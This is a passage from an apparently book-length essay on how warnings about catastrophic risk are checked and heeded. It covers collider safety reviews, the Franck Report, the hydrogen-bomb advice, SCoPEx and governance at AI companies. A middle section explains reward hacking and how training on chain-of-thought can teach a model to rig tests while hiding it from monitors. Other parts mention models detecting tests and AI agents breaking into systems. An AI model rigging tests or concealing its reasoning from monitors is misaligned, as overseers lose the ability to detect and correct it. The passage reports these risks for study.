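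Jaffe, Busza and colleagues published the revised version of their findings as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. It covers three feared disasters: a black hole that swallows ordinary matter, a change in the structure of empty space that spreads at the speed of light, and a strangelet. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei and grow, perhaps until it had converted the whole planet.

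This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, very small lumps of it lasted long enough to do damage, a collision could make such a lump, and the stable form were negatively charged. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these four conditions unlikely on theoretical grounds.

The panel also had evidence from the Moon, which has survived billions of years of being hit by cosmic rays, fast particles from space. Iron nuclei in these rays strike iron on the lunar surface about $6 \times 10^{10}$ times a second, at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator, where the panel thought strangelets were more likely to form than at RHIC. That makes about $10^{28}$ collisions in the Moon's lifetime, compared with about $2 \times 10^{11}$ gold collisions planned for RHIC over ten years.

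Cosmic-ray collisions differ from collider collisions in a way that weakens this argument. A cosmic ray arrives at high speed and hits something at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving and may break up before it does harm. A collider brings two beams together head-on and can leave the product almost stationary. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that, under sufficiently unfavourable assumptions, the Moon's survival would not be evidence that the collider was safe. But they regarded the theoretical arguments as decisive on their own and saw no reason to delay the collider.

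Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to the claim in the panel's first version that the cosmic-ray evidence left "a comfortable margin of error". The evidence showed only that the chance of disaster over ten years was below about 1 in 10,000 under one set of cautious assumptions and below about 1 in 50,000 under another. (*The Black Hole Case* (2009) puts the weakest bound at 1 in 5,000.) These are upper bounds, and the true chance could be many orders of magnitude lower. But with six billion people alive, a bound of 1 in 10,000 permits an expected loss of 600,000 lives.

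After Kent wrote to them, the panel members recalculated and lowered both bounds tenfold. They dropped the reassuring phrase, declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, and thanked him in the acknowledgements. RHIC nevertheless went ahead as planned. Kent understood that the US government had based its authorisation of the experiments partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek authorisation again. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

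The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), built by the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, went through two safety reviews. CERN's management requested the first, published in 2003, from a panel that *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) describes as independent experts. Management then commissioned the 2008 paper as an update. Four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth was at a Russian research institute.

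Their argument again starts from cosmic rays. More than $3 \times 10^{22}$ of them with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth since it formed, the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The difficulty about slow-moving products returns in the case of microscopic black holes, and here the defence has several layers:

- Black holes this small should evaporate almost at once.
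- If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped those made by cosmic rays and accumulated them by the billion, with no visible effect.
- If they were somehow both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter for billions of years, or have destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

This layered argument is better than the one for RHIC because a mistake in one layer doesn't invalidate the others. But the third layer comes mostly from a paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, and Mangano was also one of the five reviewers. The review therefore adds less independent evidence than it might seem to.

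The projects had chosen their own judges, and the people who understand an unusual collision best are usually those who want to study it. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at Brookhaven, so he had relevant data that few others had, but also ties to the laboratory. Kent didn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. He wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part, and he wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk beforehand, so that physicists wouldn't have to improvise one when a machine was nearly ready. His own success supports the first request, since he was an outsider and found a fault the panel had missed by reading the paper. It is weaker evidence that an outside panel would have reached a different conclusion about the physics.

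### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identified a problem that would remain even with perfectly impartial reviewers. A safety report doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. It gives the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

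$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very convincing, but allows one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The reader's probability is then

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

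This is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the report's own number smaller would hardly lower the total. Mangano once spoke at Oxford of probabilities below $10^{-40}$, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The total would still be one in a million with that figure and the same doubts about the argument.

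A 1 in 1,000 chance that a scientific argument is flawed is probably not too pessimistic an estimate in general. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. The main published bound on strangelets at RHIC, which used the observed rate of exploding stars, took about 30 steps to derive. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

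A mistake can be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. In 1954, bomb designers at Los Alamos made a mistake in the model. They expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts in a hard science with good theory and an obvious reason to get it right, much like the people who had ruled out a bomb igniting the atmosphere.

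RHIC's safety case had a flaw of its own. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If natural collisions did destroy planets, the only people able to consider the question would be on planets that had escaped by luck. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below $10^{-12}$ a year, but the experts on whom the laboratory relied had missed the flaw.

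Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC, supposing for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. Since a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the second term would have to be below $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to be so confident. They concluded that the 2008 review should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

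The argument is most open to dispute here because it depends on $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, which nobody knows how to estimate. Jaffe and colleagues had already given a partial answer for RHIC. They wrote that the assumptions that make the cosmic-ray evidence useless don't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. Even if the Moon's survival proves nothing, all the theoretical reasons against strangelets remain, so the chance of disaster given that particular flaw could be tiny. This is a good reply when one of several arguments fails, but it's weaker when the flaw is in the theory they all share.

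Ord and colleagues addressed the objection that their formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They answered that nobody can name a way in which dropping a pencil would end the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it. For strangelets, there is at least a proposed mechanism. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would still rise to about one in ten million.

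"Probing the Improbable" recommends repeating the calculations independently, looking for separate arguments that lead to the same conclusion, and having a "red" team try to prove the danger while a "blue" team assesses it objectively, with several rounds of mutual criticism. A scientist outside a project can help with these checks without a formal role. Demonstrating a single flaw raises the probability that the argument is unsound for everyone who relies on it, whether or not that flaw turns out to matter.

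### A warning about training on a model's reasoning

The closest counterpart in AI is a warning about training that rewards or penalises a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many current models produce before an answer or action. Another program, called a monitor, can read this reasoning and flag signs of bad intent. This works surprisingly well, because models about to exploit a flaw in their task have written things like "Let's hack". If developers train on the reasoning itself, they may lose this way of detecting bad intent.

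In a simple example with invented rewards, a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, and it can either do the work properly or rig the tests. Rigging always earns a reward of 1, while proper work earns less on average because it sometimes fails. The developer then subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the model's chain of thought mentions rigging.

| What the model does | Average reward |
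|---|---|
| Works properly and passes 60% of the time | 0.6 |
| Rigs the tests and writes about it | $1 - \lambda$ |
| Rigs the tests without writing about it | 1 |

Cheating without admitting it earns the highest reward, however large $\lambda$ is. If the model ever does this by chance, reinforcement learning will strengthen the behaviour. The monitor would then report that the cheating had stopped, when the model had only stopped admitting it.

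In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published experiments on monitoring a model's reasoning and on the danger of training on it directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites them as evidence that a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch more misbehaviour than one that sees only actions. It also cites them for the concern that such training may make the reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

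The paper by Korbak and colleagues has an unusual list of authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon as well as academics and people at independent safety organisations. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, endorsed it. Like Teller in 1942, many of these people were raising a problem with their own colleagues rather than warning a company from outside.

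Korbak and colleagues expect the written reasoning to be informative because of how the models are built. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, in which information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers as the model produces each token. The model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it as a token and reading it again. It must therefore use the chain of thought for any problem that needs a long enough series of steps. This would remove the third row in the illustration above, as long as rigging the tests was difficult enough to need written planning.

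But this is much weaker than the energy balance for the atmosphere. The model must write something, but nothing guarantees that people can understand it, or that the damning part of the reasoning will be in the part that has to be written. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning anyway. And the window could close in several ways:

- A developer may train the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter, or to keep offensive content out of it.
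- The pressure may be indirect. If training makes a model's final answers look good to a grader, the same habits can spread to the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.
- Very large amounts of reinforcement learning may let the reasoning drift away from readable English, since only the result earns a reward.
- A new design may let models do long reasoning in internal numbers, without writing any of it down.

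A developer can break the rule by accident through the indirect route. If people who rate a model's answers can also see its reasoning, their preferences about the reasoning may affect the reward, even though the developer never meant to train on it. Showing the reasoning to customers could have a similar effect, because the company would face pressure to make it look respectable. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues took no position on whether developers should publish it.

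Korbak and colleagues ask developers to create good tests of monitorability, meaning how far a monitor can rely on a model's chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. They also ask developers to publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models and to consider them when deciding on training and release. If monitorability falls during a training run, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. They do not rule out training on the chain of thought, and think a developer could reasonably do it if it made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor.

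A company can easily endorse advice this flexible, but anyone else would find it hard to enforce. If a chain of thought shows no misbehavior, the model may be well behaved or may have learned to leave misbehavior out of its reasoning, and an outsider who sees only the text can't tell which. To judge whether a company has followed the advice, an outsider would need to know what its graders could see during training, which usually only the company knows. Published measurements would help, but *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025) still described efficient measurement as an open problem. It proposed asking a capable language model to grade reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning that matters). A model that had learned to write a plausible but false account might score well on both.

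### What makes a claim checkable

Checking took little effort in all of these cases. Bethe needed pencil and paper, Brookhaven needed four physicists for a few months at most, and a developer can train a model with and without a penalty on its reasoning and compare the two. The sacrifice required if a check confirmed the danger varied far more. If Bethe had found that nitrogen would burn, the United States would have had to give up the atomic bomb in the middle of a war, and a real strangelet danger would have made RHIC useless. A developer that takes the chain-of-thought warning seriously gives up some training techniques and perhaps some performance, but can continue the run. In the inequality for delay, $C$ is small, so even a modest probability of harm is reason enough to comply. Complying also helps the developer, which needs readable reasoning to supervise its own models.

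None of the physics warnings ended in a finding of danger, so they can't show how the people running a project respond when they learn that an objection is right. The chain-of-thought warning is a better test of that, but an easier one to pass, because heeding it requires little of developers.

The broad warning that a sufficiently capable AI system may escape human control is harder to check, and acting on it would require much more of developers. The physicists of 1946 didn't know how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed the worst, and their calculations still showed that the atmosphere was safe. That method doesn't work for an AI model, because assuming that it is both very capable and hostile already assumes the disaster. There is also no natural evidence comparable to the Moon's survival of billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. And unlike nitrogen, models sometimes recognise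 that they are being tested, which can change what they do.

Even the event is hard to define. Physicists who disagreed about strangelets agreed on what destroying the Earth would mean, but "loss of control" might mean a model that ignores an instruction to stop, one that copies itself to another company's computers, or a gradual handover of decisions that nobody can reverse. Two experts can give very different probabilities because they have different events in mind. In the notation of Ord and colleagues, there is no agreed $X$, and no argument $A$ that most of the field accepts, so nobody can calculate even the first term of the formula.

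Developers can still test parts of the broad claim. They can measure whether a model can break into a well-defended network, as OpenAI did before saying that Astra might reach the Critical level of its cybersecurity scale. They can also test whether a model attacks the systems around it when a task is very hard, or hides its reasoning when it can detect that a monitor is reading it. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a theory of rare disasters against the smaller, more common ones that it predicts. AI is better suited to this check than collider physics, because there have been real break-ins by AI agents but no small strangelet disasters to count. Experts still dispute whether a count of small failures, most of which people noticed and stopped, is useful evidence about a large one that they might not be able to stop.

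## Official scientific advice that could be overruled

When no calculation can settle whether a project is too dangerous, the people in charge often ask a committee of scientists. An official adviser has advantages over an outside critic. Somebody has asked for the advice, so it should reach a person who can act on it. The adviser can usually see secret or commercially sensitive information and question the people doing the work. Some advisers are also entitled to an answer. In Britain, the government must respond to the Climate Change Committee's annual progress reports.

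Giving experts a formal role helps their warnings reach the decision-maker, who can still reject them. Even a duty to reply only obliges the decision-maker to explain the refusal. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous general-purpose model, but the European Commission decides whether to investigate.

### The Chicago scientists and the bombing of Japan

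In 1945, scientists who had helped to build the atomic bomb objected to the plan for using it, but not to the research, which was nearly finished. None of their documents asked the Manhattan Project to stop work. The case is useful because historians have traced how far up the hierarchy each document went.

The Interim Committee advised the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, on atomic policy. By 1 June it had concluded that the United States should bomb Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a Scientific Panel linked the committee to the working scientists. The panel's members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Compton told his staff about the committee's findings on 2 June. On 11 June, seven of them, led by the physicist James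 Franck, finished a report opposing a surprise attack.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, expected an arms race to begin by the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. If the United States hoped for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons, they argued, it should first show the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack would destroy the trust the agreement needed. If it expected no agreement, it should delay the race, because it needed five or six more years to build a large stockpile.

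The report was meant to persuade both optimists and pessimists, but its two arguments lead to different recommendations. A pessimist who accepted the second argument would oppose any early demonstration, even on a barren island.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton had added a cover note complaining that the report left out the lives an attack would probably save. The museum doubts that Stimson ever saw the report. But the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, lists a memorandum of 26 June in which Stimson's assistant George Harrison summarised its main arguments for him. Stimson therefore probably did receive the case against a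 surprise attack, but only in summary and two weeks after Franck delivered the report.

By then he had other scientific advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945*, a panel of Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that scientists disagreed about how to use the bomb first. The panel could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also disclaimed any special competence in political, social and military problems. Whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender was mostly a question about Japanese politics, so on the panel's own account its opinion deserved little more weight than Franck's. But Stimson had asked for the panel's opinion, and the Interim Committee agreed with it on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US government's office of scientific and technical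 information.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, tried to reach President Truman directly. His first petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. Szilard collected 59 signatures in Chicago but did not submit it. He then softened the petition to attract more support. The 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. It carried 70 names, including his own, only 11 more than the first. Twenty of the signers were research assistants or had "junior" in their job titles, but they also included Eugene Wigner, one of the leading physicists of the time.

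The petition also collected 67 signatures at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, before the military stopped it as a security risk. It collected none at Los Alamos, where Edward Teller had meant to circulate it. Teller later said that Oppenheimer talked him out of it, arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to apply that kind of pressure. Oppenheimer had signed the panel's advice to bomb Japan a month before that.

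General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces the petition from Szilard to Compton, then to the officer Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who didn't send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima was bombed. Groves had been looking for evidence to use against Szilard since at least 4 July. Few of the signers could continue working on weapons after the war, though some didn't want to.

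Compton had meanwhile arranged a poll of the Chicago staff. About two thirds of the academic personnel in the sections polled took part, according to Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
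| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People with opposing views could cite this result. Of the voters, 108 (72%) wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use, which was not the government's plan. But the most popular option didn't define a "military demonstration in Japan". If it meant bombing a real target, then 92 voters (61%) had accepted some immediate military use in Japan. Only 19 opposed any military use. The results went to Compton, who had joined in the panel's advice a month earlier.

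Delivering these documents more effectively might not have changed anything. The National Security Archive reports that historians disagree over whether Truman made a real choice. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, while Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he chose between various forms of diplomacy and warfare. If Bernstein is right, there would have been no decision for the petition to influence even if it had reached Truman.

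### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Four years later, scientists had the access that Szilard had lacked, through the General Advisory Committee. This committee, set up by law and chaired by Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In September 1949 the United States found that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, years earlier than most American experts had predicted. The commission then asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super". The committee met for two days at the end of October and heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), the State Department and the commission's intelligence staff.

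In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), all eight members present (the ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe) agreed that it would be wrong at that moment to commit the country to an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they recommended studying how to produce more fissile material and working harder on atomic weapons for battlefield use.

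The committee objected to the size of the new bomb. Once a design could ignite deuterium, its makers could add more of this cheap fuel without limit, and the committee saw no way of using such a weapon only on military targets. Smaller hydrogen bombs would have no economic advantage over ordinary atomic ones. The committee also thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. This honest estimate can't have helped the committee's case, since it gave a president worried about the Soviet Union reason to think the bomb would probably work.

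The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed an annex saying the United States should never build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi used harsher moral language, calling the bomb evil "in any light", but their policy left more room to change course. They recommended inviting other countries to join a pledge against the weapon, and they believed American instruments could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. That claim was also important in the scientists' later campaign for a nuclear test ban.

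In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, the commission's chairman, Lilienthal (1949), passed this advice to Truman on 9 November, along with the divided views of the five commissioners. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against the weapon. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and build the weapon if that failed. All five accepted the same technical premises, so the split was about politics. Dean argued that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Smyth replied, in effect, that Truman could reverse a decision against the bomb more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

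Supporters of the bomb had access too. Lilienthal wrote in his memorandum that several scientists had become "missionaries" for it. Teller was pressing for rapid development, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a letter that McMahon called easily the longest he had ever written to him. On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Two days later Strauss also wrote to Truman. Truman complained of "being blitzed", according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

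Secrecy may have made this lobbying more effective, because it kept the public from joining either side while a senator, a general or a weapons scientist with the right clearance could take part. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, only a few people were involved until late in the debate.

On 31 January 1950, after considering a report from a special committee of the National Security Council, Truman ordered the commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible (Truman, 1950, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). He left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department jointly. Read narrowly, this order was not the all-out effort that the advisers had unanimously opposed. Oppenheimer also later testified that their opposition could not have been "unqualified and permanent" (quoted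 in Time, *The Oppenheimer Case*).

But six of the eight had asked for a public promise not to build the bomb. Truman instead announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) that work on it would continue. Neither his order nor his statement answered the committee's arguments, and he was not obliged to answer them.

### Whether Soviet competition explains the refusal

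The usual explanation, for which there is good evidence, is that no scientific advice could have stopped the hydrogen bomb once Americans believed that the Soviet Union might be racing to build one too. Los Alamos scientists had suggested the weapon during the war, but for years nobody forced a presidential decision on it. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, traced the debate to a memorandum he had written after the Soviet test. Truman said that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

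Yet the three commissioners who recommended against the hydrogen bomb had the same fear. Like the other two, they accepted that the Soviet Union could probably build one about as fast as the United States could. But a possible Soviet bomb made an American one necessary only if having the weapon would offer protection against a rival who had it, and the General Advisory Committee denied this. Its majority argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be comparably effective to hydrogen bombs for reprisal.

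In terms of the inequality for delay, the committee argued in effect that $C$ was small because the country already had an adequate deterrent. The Joint Chiefs thought $C$ was enormous. Truman accepted the estimate of the Joint Chiefs, who were responsible for fighting a war. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, written after the government declassified the report, judged that the committee's advice had been basically correct.

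Soviet competition probably explains why the hydrogen bomb became urgent in 1949, but the 1945 case is further evidence that official advice can be overruled without pressure from a rival. Germany had surrendered, and Japan had no atomic bomb. Szilard's petition even cited the end of the German threat as a reason for restraint, and the advice still failed. The war, which was killing people every day, created a different kind of pressure.

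### Harvard's balloon

SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, was a Harvard project to study solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Researchers led by the chemist Frank Keutsch planned to release at most about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon roughly 20 kilometres up and measure its effects. The first flight, scheduled for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles.

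Harvard had set up an independent advisory committee for the project in 2019. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of Scandinavia, Finland and Russia, and Swedish environmental groups wrote to object that nobody had consulted the Saami or the Swedish public. They also rejected solar geoengineering itself, saying it could have catastrophic consequences and weaken the will to cut emissions. A balloon that released nothing was physically harmless, so no measurement from the flight could have resolved this objection.

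At the end of March the advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until there had been public engagement in Sweden, including with Indigenous people. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew at about the same time, and the flight never took place. In March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment.

Local opposition was probably the main reason the 2021 flight didn't happen. The committee's recommendation took up the Saami Council's complaint about consultation, and once the space corporation had withdrawn, the team couldn't have flown from Kiruna even with the committee's approval. The committee did affect what happened next, because the team had agreed in advance to an outside review, so Harvard couldn't easily move the balloon to another country and carry on as if the launch site had been the only problem.

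Keutsch made the separate decision to end the project and turn to other research. The committee had asked for engagement first, and nobody with authority ordered him to give up. Three years without a flight presumably made that choice easier, but there is no way to know whether he would have continued if the test had gone ahead in 2021. Other people continued to work on solar geoengineering, and in 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, announced funding for small outdoor experiments.

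### Why the balloon was easier to stop

| | Bombing of Japan, 1945 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | SCoPEx, 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative to going ahead | Continue the war by other means | Rely on better atomic bombs | Do other research |
| Secrecy | Nearly complete | Nearly complete until late in the debate | Little |
| Rival | None with an atomic bomb, but a war in progress | Soviet Union | No military rival |
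| Advisers | Scientific Panel and Franck's group disagreed | United against an all-out effort, divided on renunciation | One recommendation |

SCoPEx was easier to stop on every row, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most, though details within the cases help a little. Agreement among advisers was not enough, since the General Advisory Committee unanimously opposed an all-out effort and Truman still rejected its majority's main request. Disagreement may hurt advisers' influence more than agreement helps it, because a decision-maker can reject one group of scientists' advice by citing another's, as Stimson could in June 1945.

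An alternative matters only if the decision-maker believes in it. Truman's advisers had described one, relying on atomic bombs, but the Joint Chiefs didn't think those would be enough. Keutsch could give up the balloon and still have a career in atmospheric chemistry.

Openness helped the objectors to SCoPEx because they knew about the flight four months ahead and knew who would launch it, so they could appeal to a company that was free to refuse. In 1945 the objectors' only official route to Truman was through Groves, who wanted them to fail. In 1949 the commission warned Truman that an all-out programme would need the scientific community's support, and doubted that the programme would get it unless leading scientists agreed with the policy. Enough scientists agreed to work on the bomb, and the United States tested one in 1952.

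A frontier developer's position is closer to Truman's than to Keutsch's. It has rivals, keeps most of its plans secret and may see no acceptable alternative to its next model. It depends on outside suppliers of chips, electricity and often data centres, but they generally profit from the training run, whereas the Swedish Space Corporation had little to gain from a controversial balloon flight.

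## Safety staff, boards and outside evaluators inside AI companies

Safety researchers at a frontier developer don't have to send their objections through a hostile intermediary. Many work in the same building as the chief executive, and their employers have published rules that specify who must consider a safety concern and who makes the final decision. At OpenAI in 2023, however, the board turned out not to have the final authority it held on paper.

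### How an objection moves through a company

Suppose a researcher finds that a model in training has become dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each have a published framework for dangerous capabilities. Under these frameworks, the objection would take roughly the following paths:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
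| Who raises it | Testing staff, or any employee through a complaints procedure | Testing staff, or any employee, anonymously if they wish | Testing staff |
| Who reviews it and recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal safety councils |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's governance councils and executives |
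| Who can reverse the decision | Board of directors | Board of directors | Senior executives and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent |

OpenAI's leaders appoint senior staff to its Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. The chief executive can reject the group's recommendations. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release once a model reaches the "High" level, but requires them during development only at the "Critical" level. An objection to training therefore has little formal force until a model is near the "Critical" level, though OpenAI has promised to rewrite the framework, which may change this.

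OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety work. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's safety framework would allow the release. This gives a veto to people who don't run the company. The agreement mentions halting releases, but it is less clear that the committee could halt a training run.

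Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, held the post in late 2026. The board oversees both men. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, advises the company and can appoint a majority of the directors, who could replace the chief executive. The Trust can't order anyone to stop a training run. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

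Google DeepMind's councils can refuse to approve the release of a model that has reached a critical capability, but their members work for Google. The only body above them with outside members is Alphabet's board, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control most of the shareholder votes. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021.

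A review procedure is only useful if people bring problems to it and executives take the results seriously. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the break-in at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. If the allegations are right, OpenAI's advisory group, board committee and written framework, all in place throughout, did not prevent the incidents.

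### The five days in which OpenAI's board lost

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had more formal power than almost any other body that has overseen an AI company. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, even at investors' expense. A majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had no board seat, although it had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI.

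On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman: Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

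Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter telling the board to resign and reinstate Altman. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them all of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

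Nobody had overruled the board or found that it lacked authority, but if it had held firm, it would have controlled a company with almost no staff. AI researchers usually give up a lot by leaving, which makes a threat to resign hard to believe. Microsoft's offer removed most of that loss and so made the threat credible. Employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed without Altman. The threat of departures ($D$ in the inequality for delay) can make a company more cautious, but here employees used it against the board.

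People still dispute how much safety had to do with Altman's removal. Shear said publicly that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the decision resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Two months later, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In one example from Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, he told directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three new GPT-4 features, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

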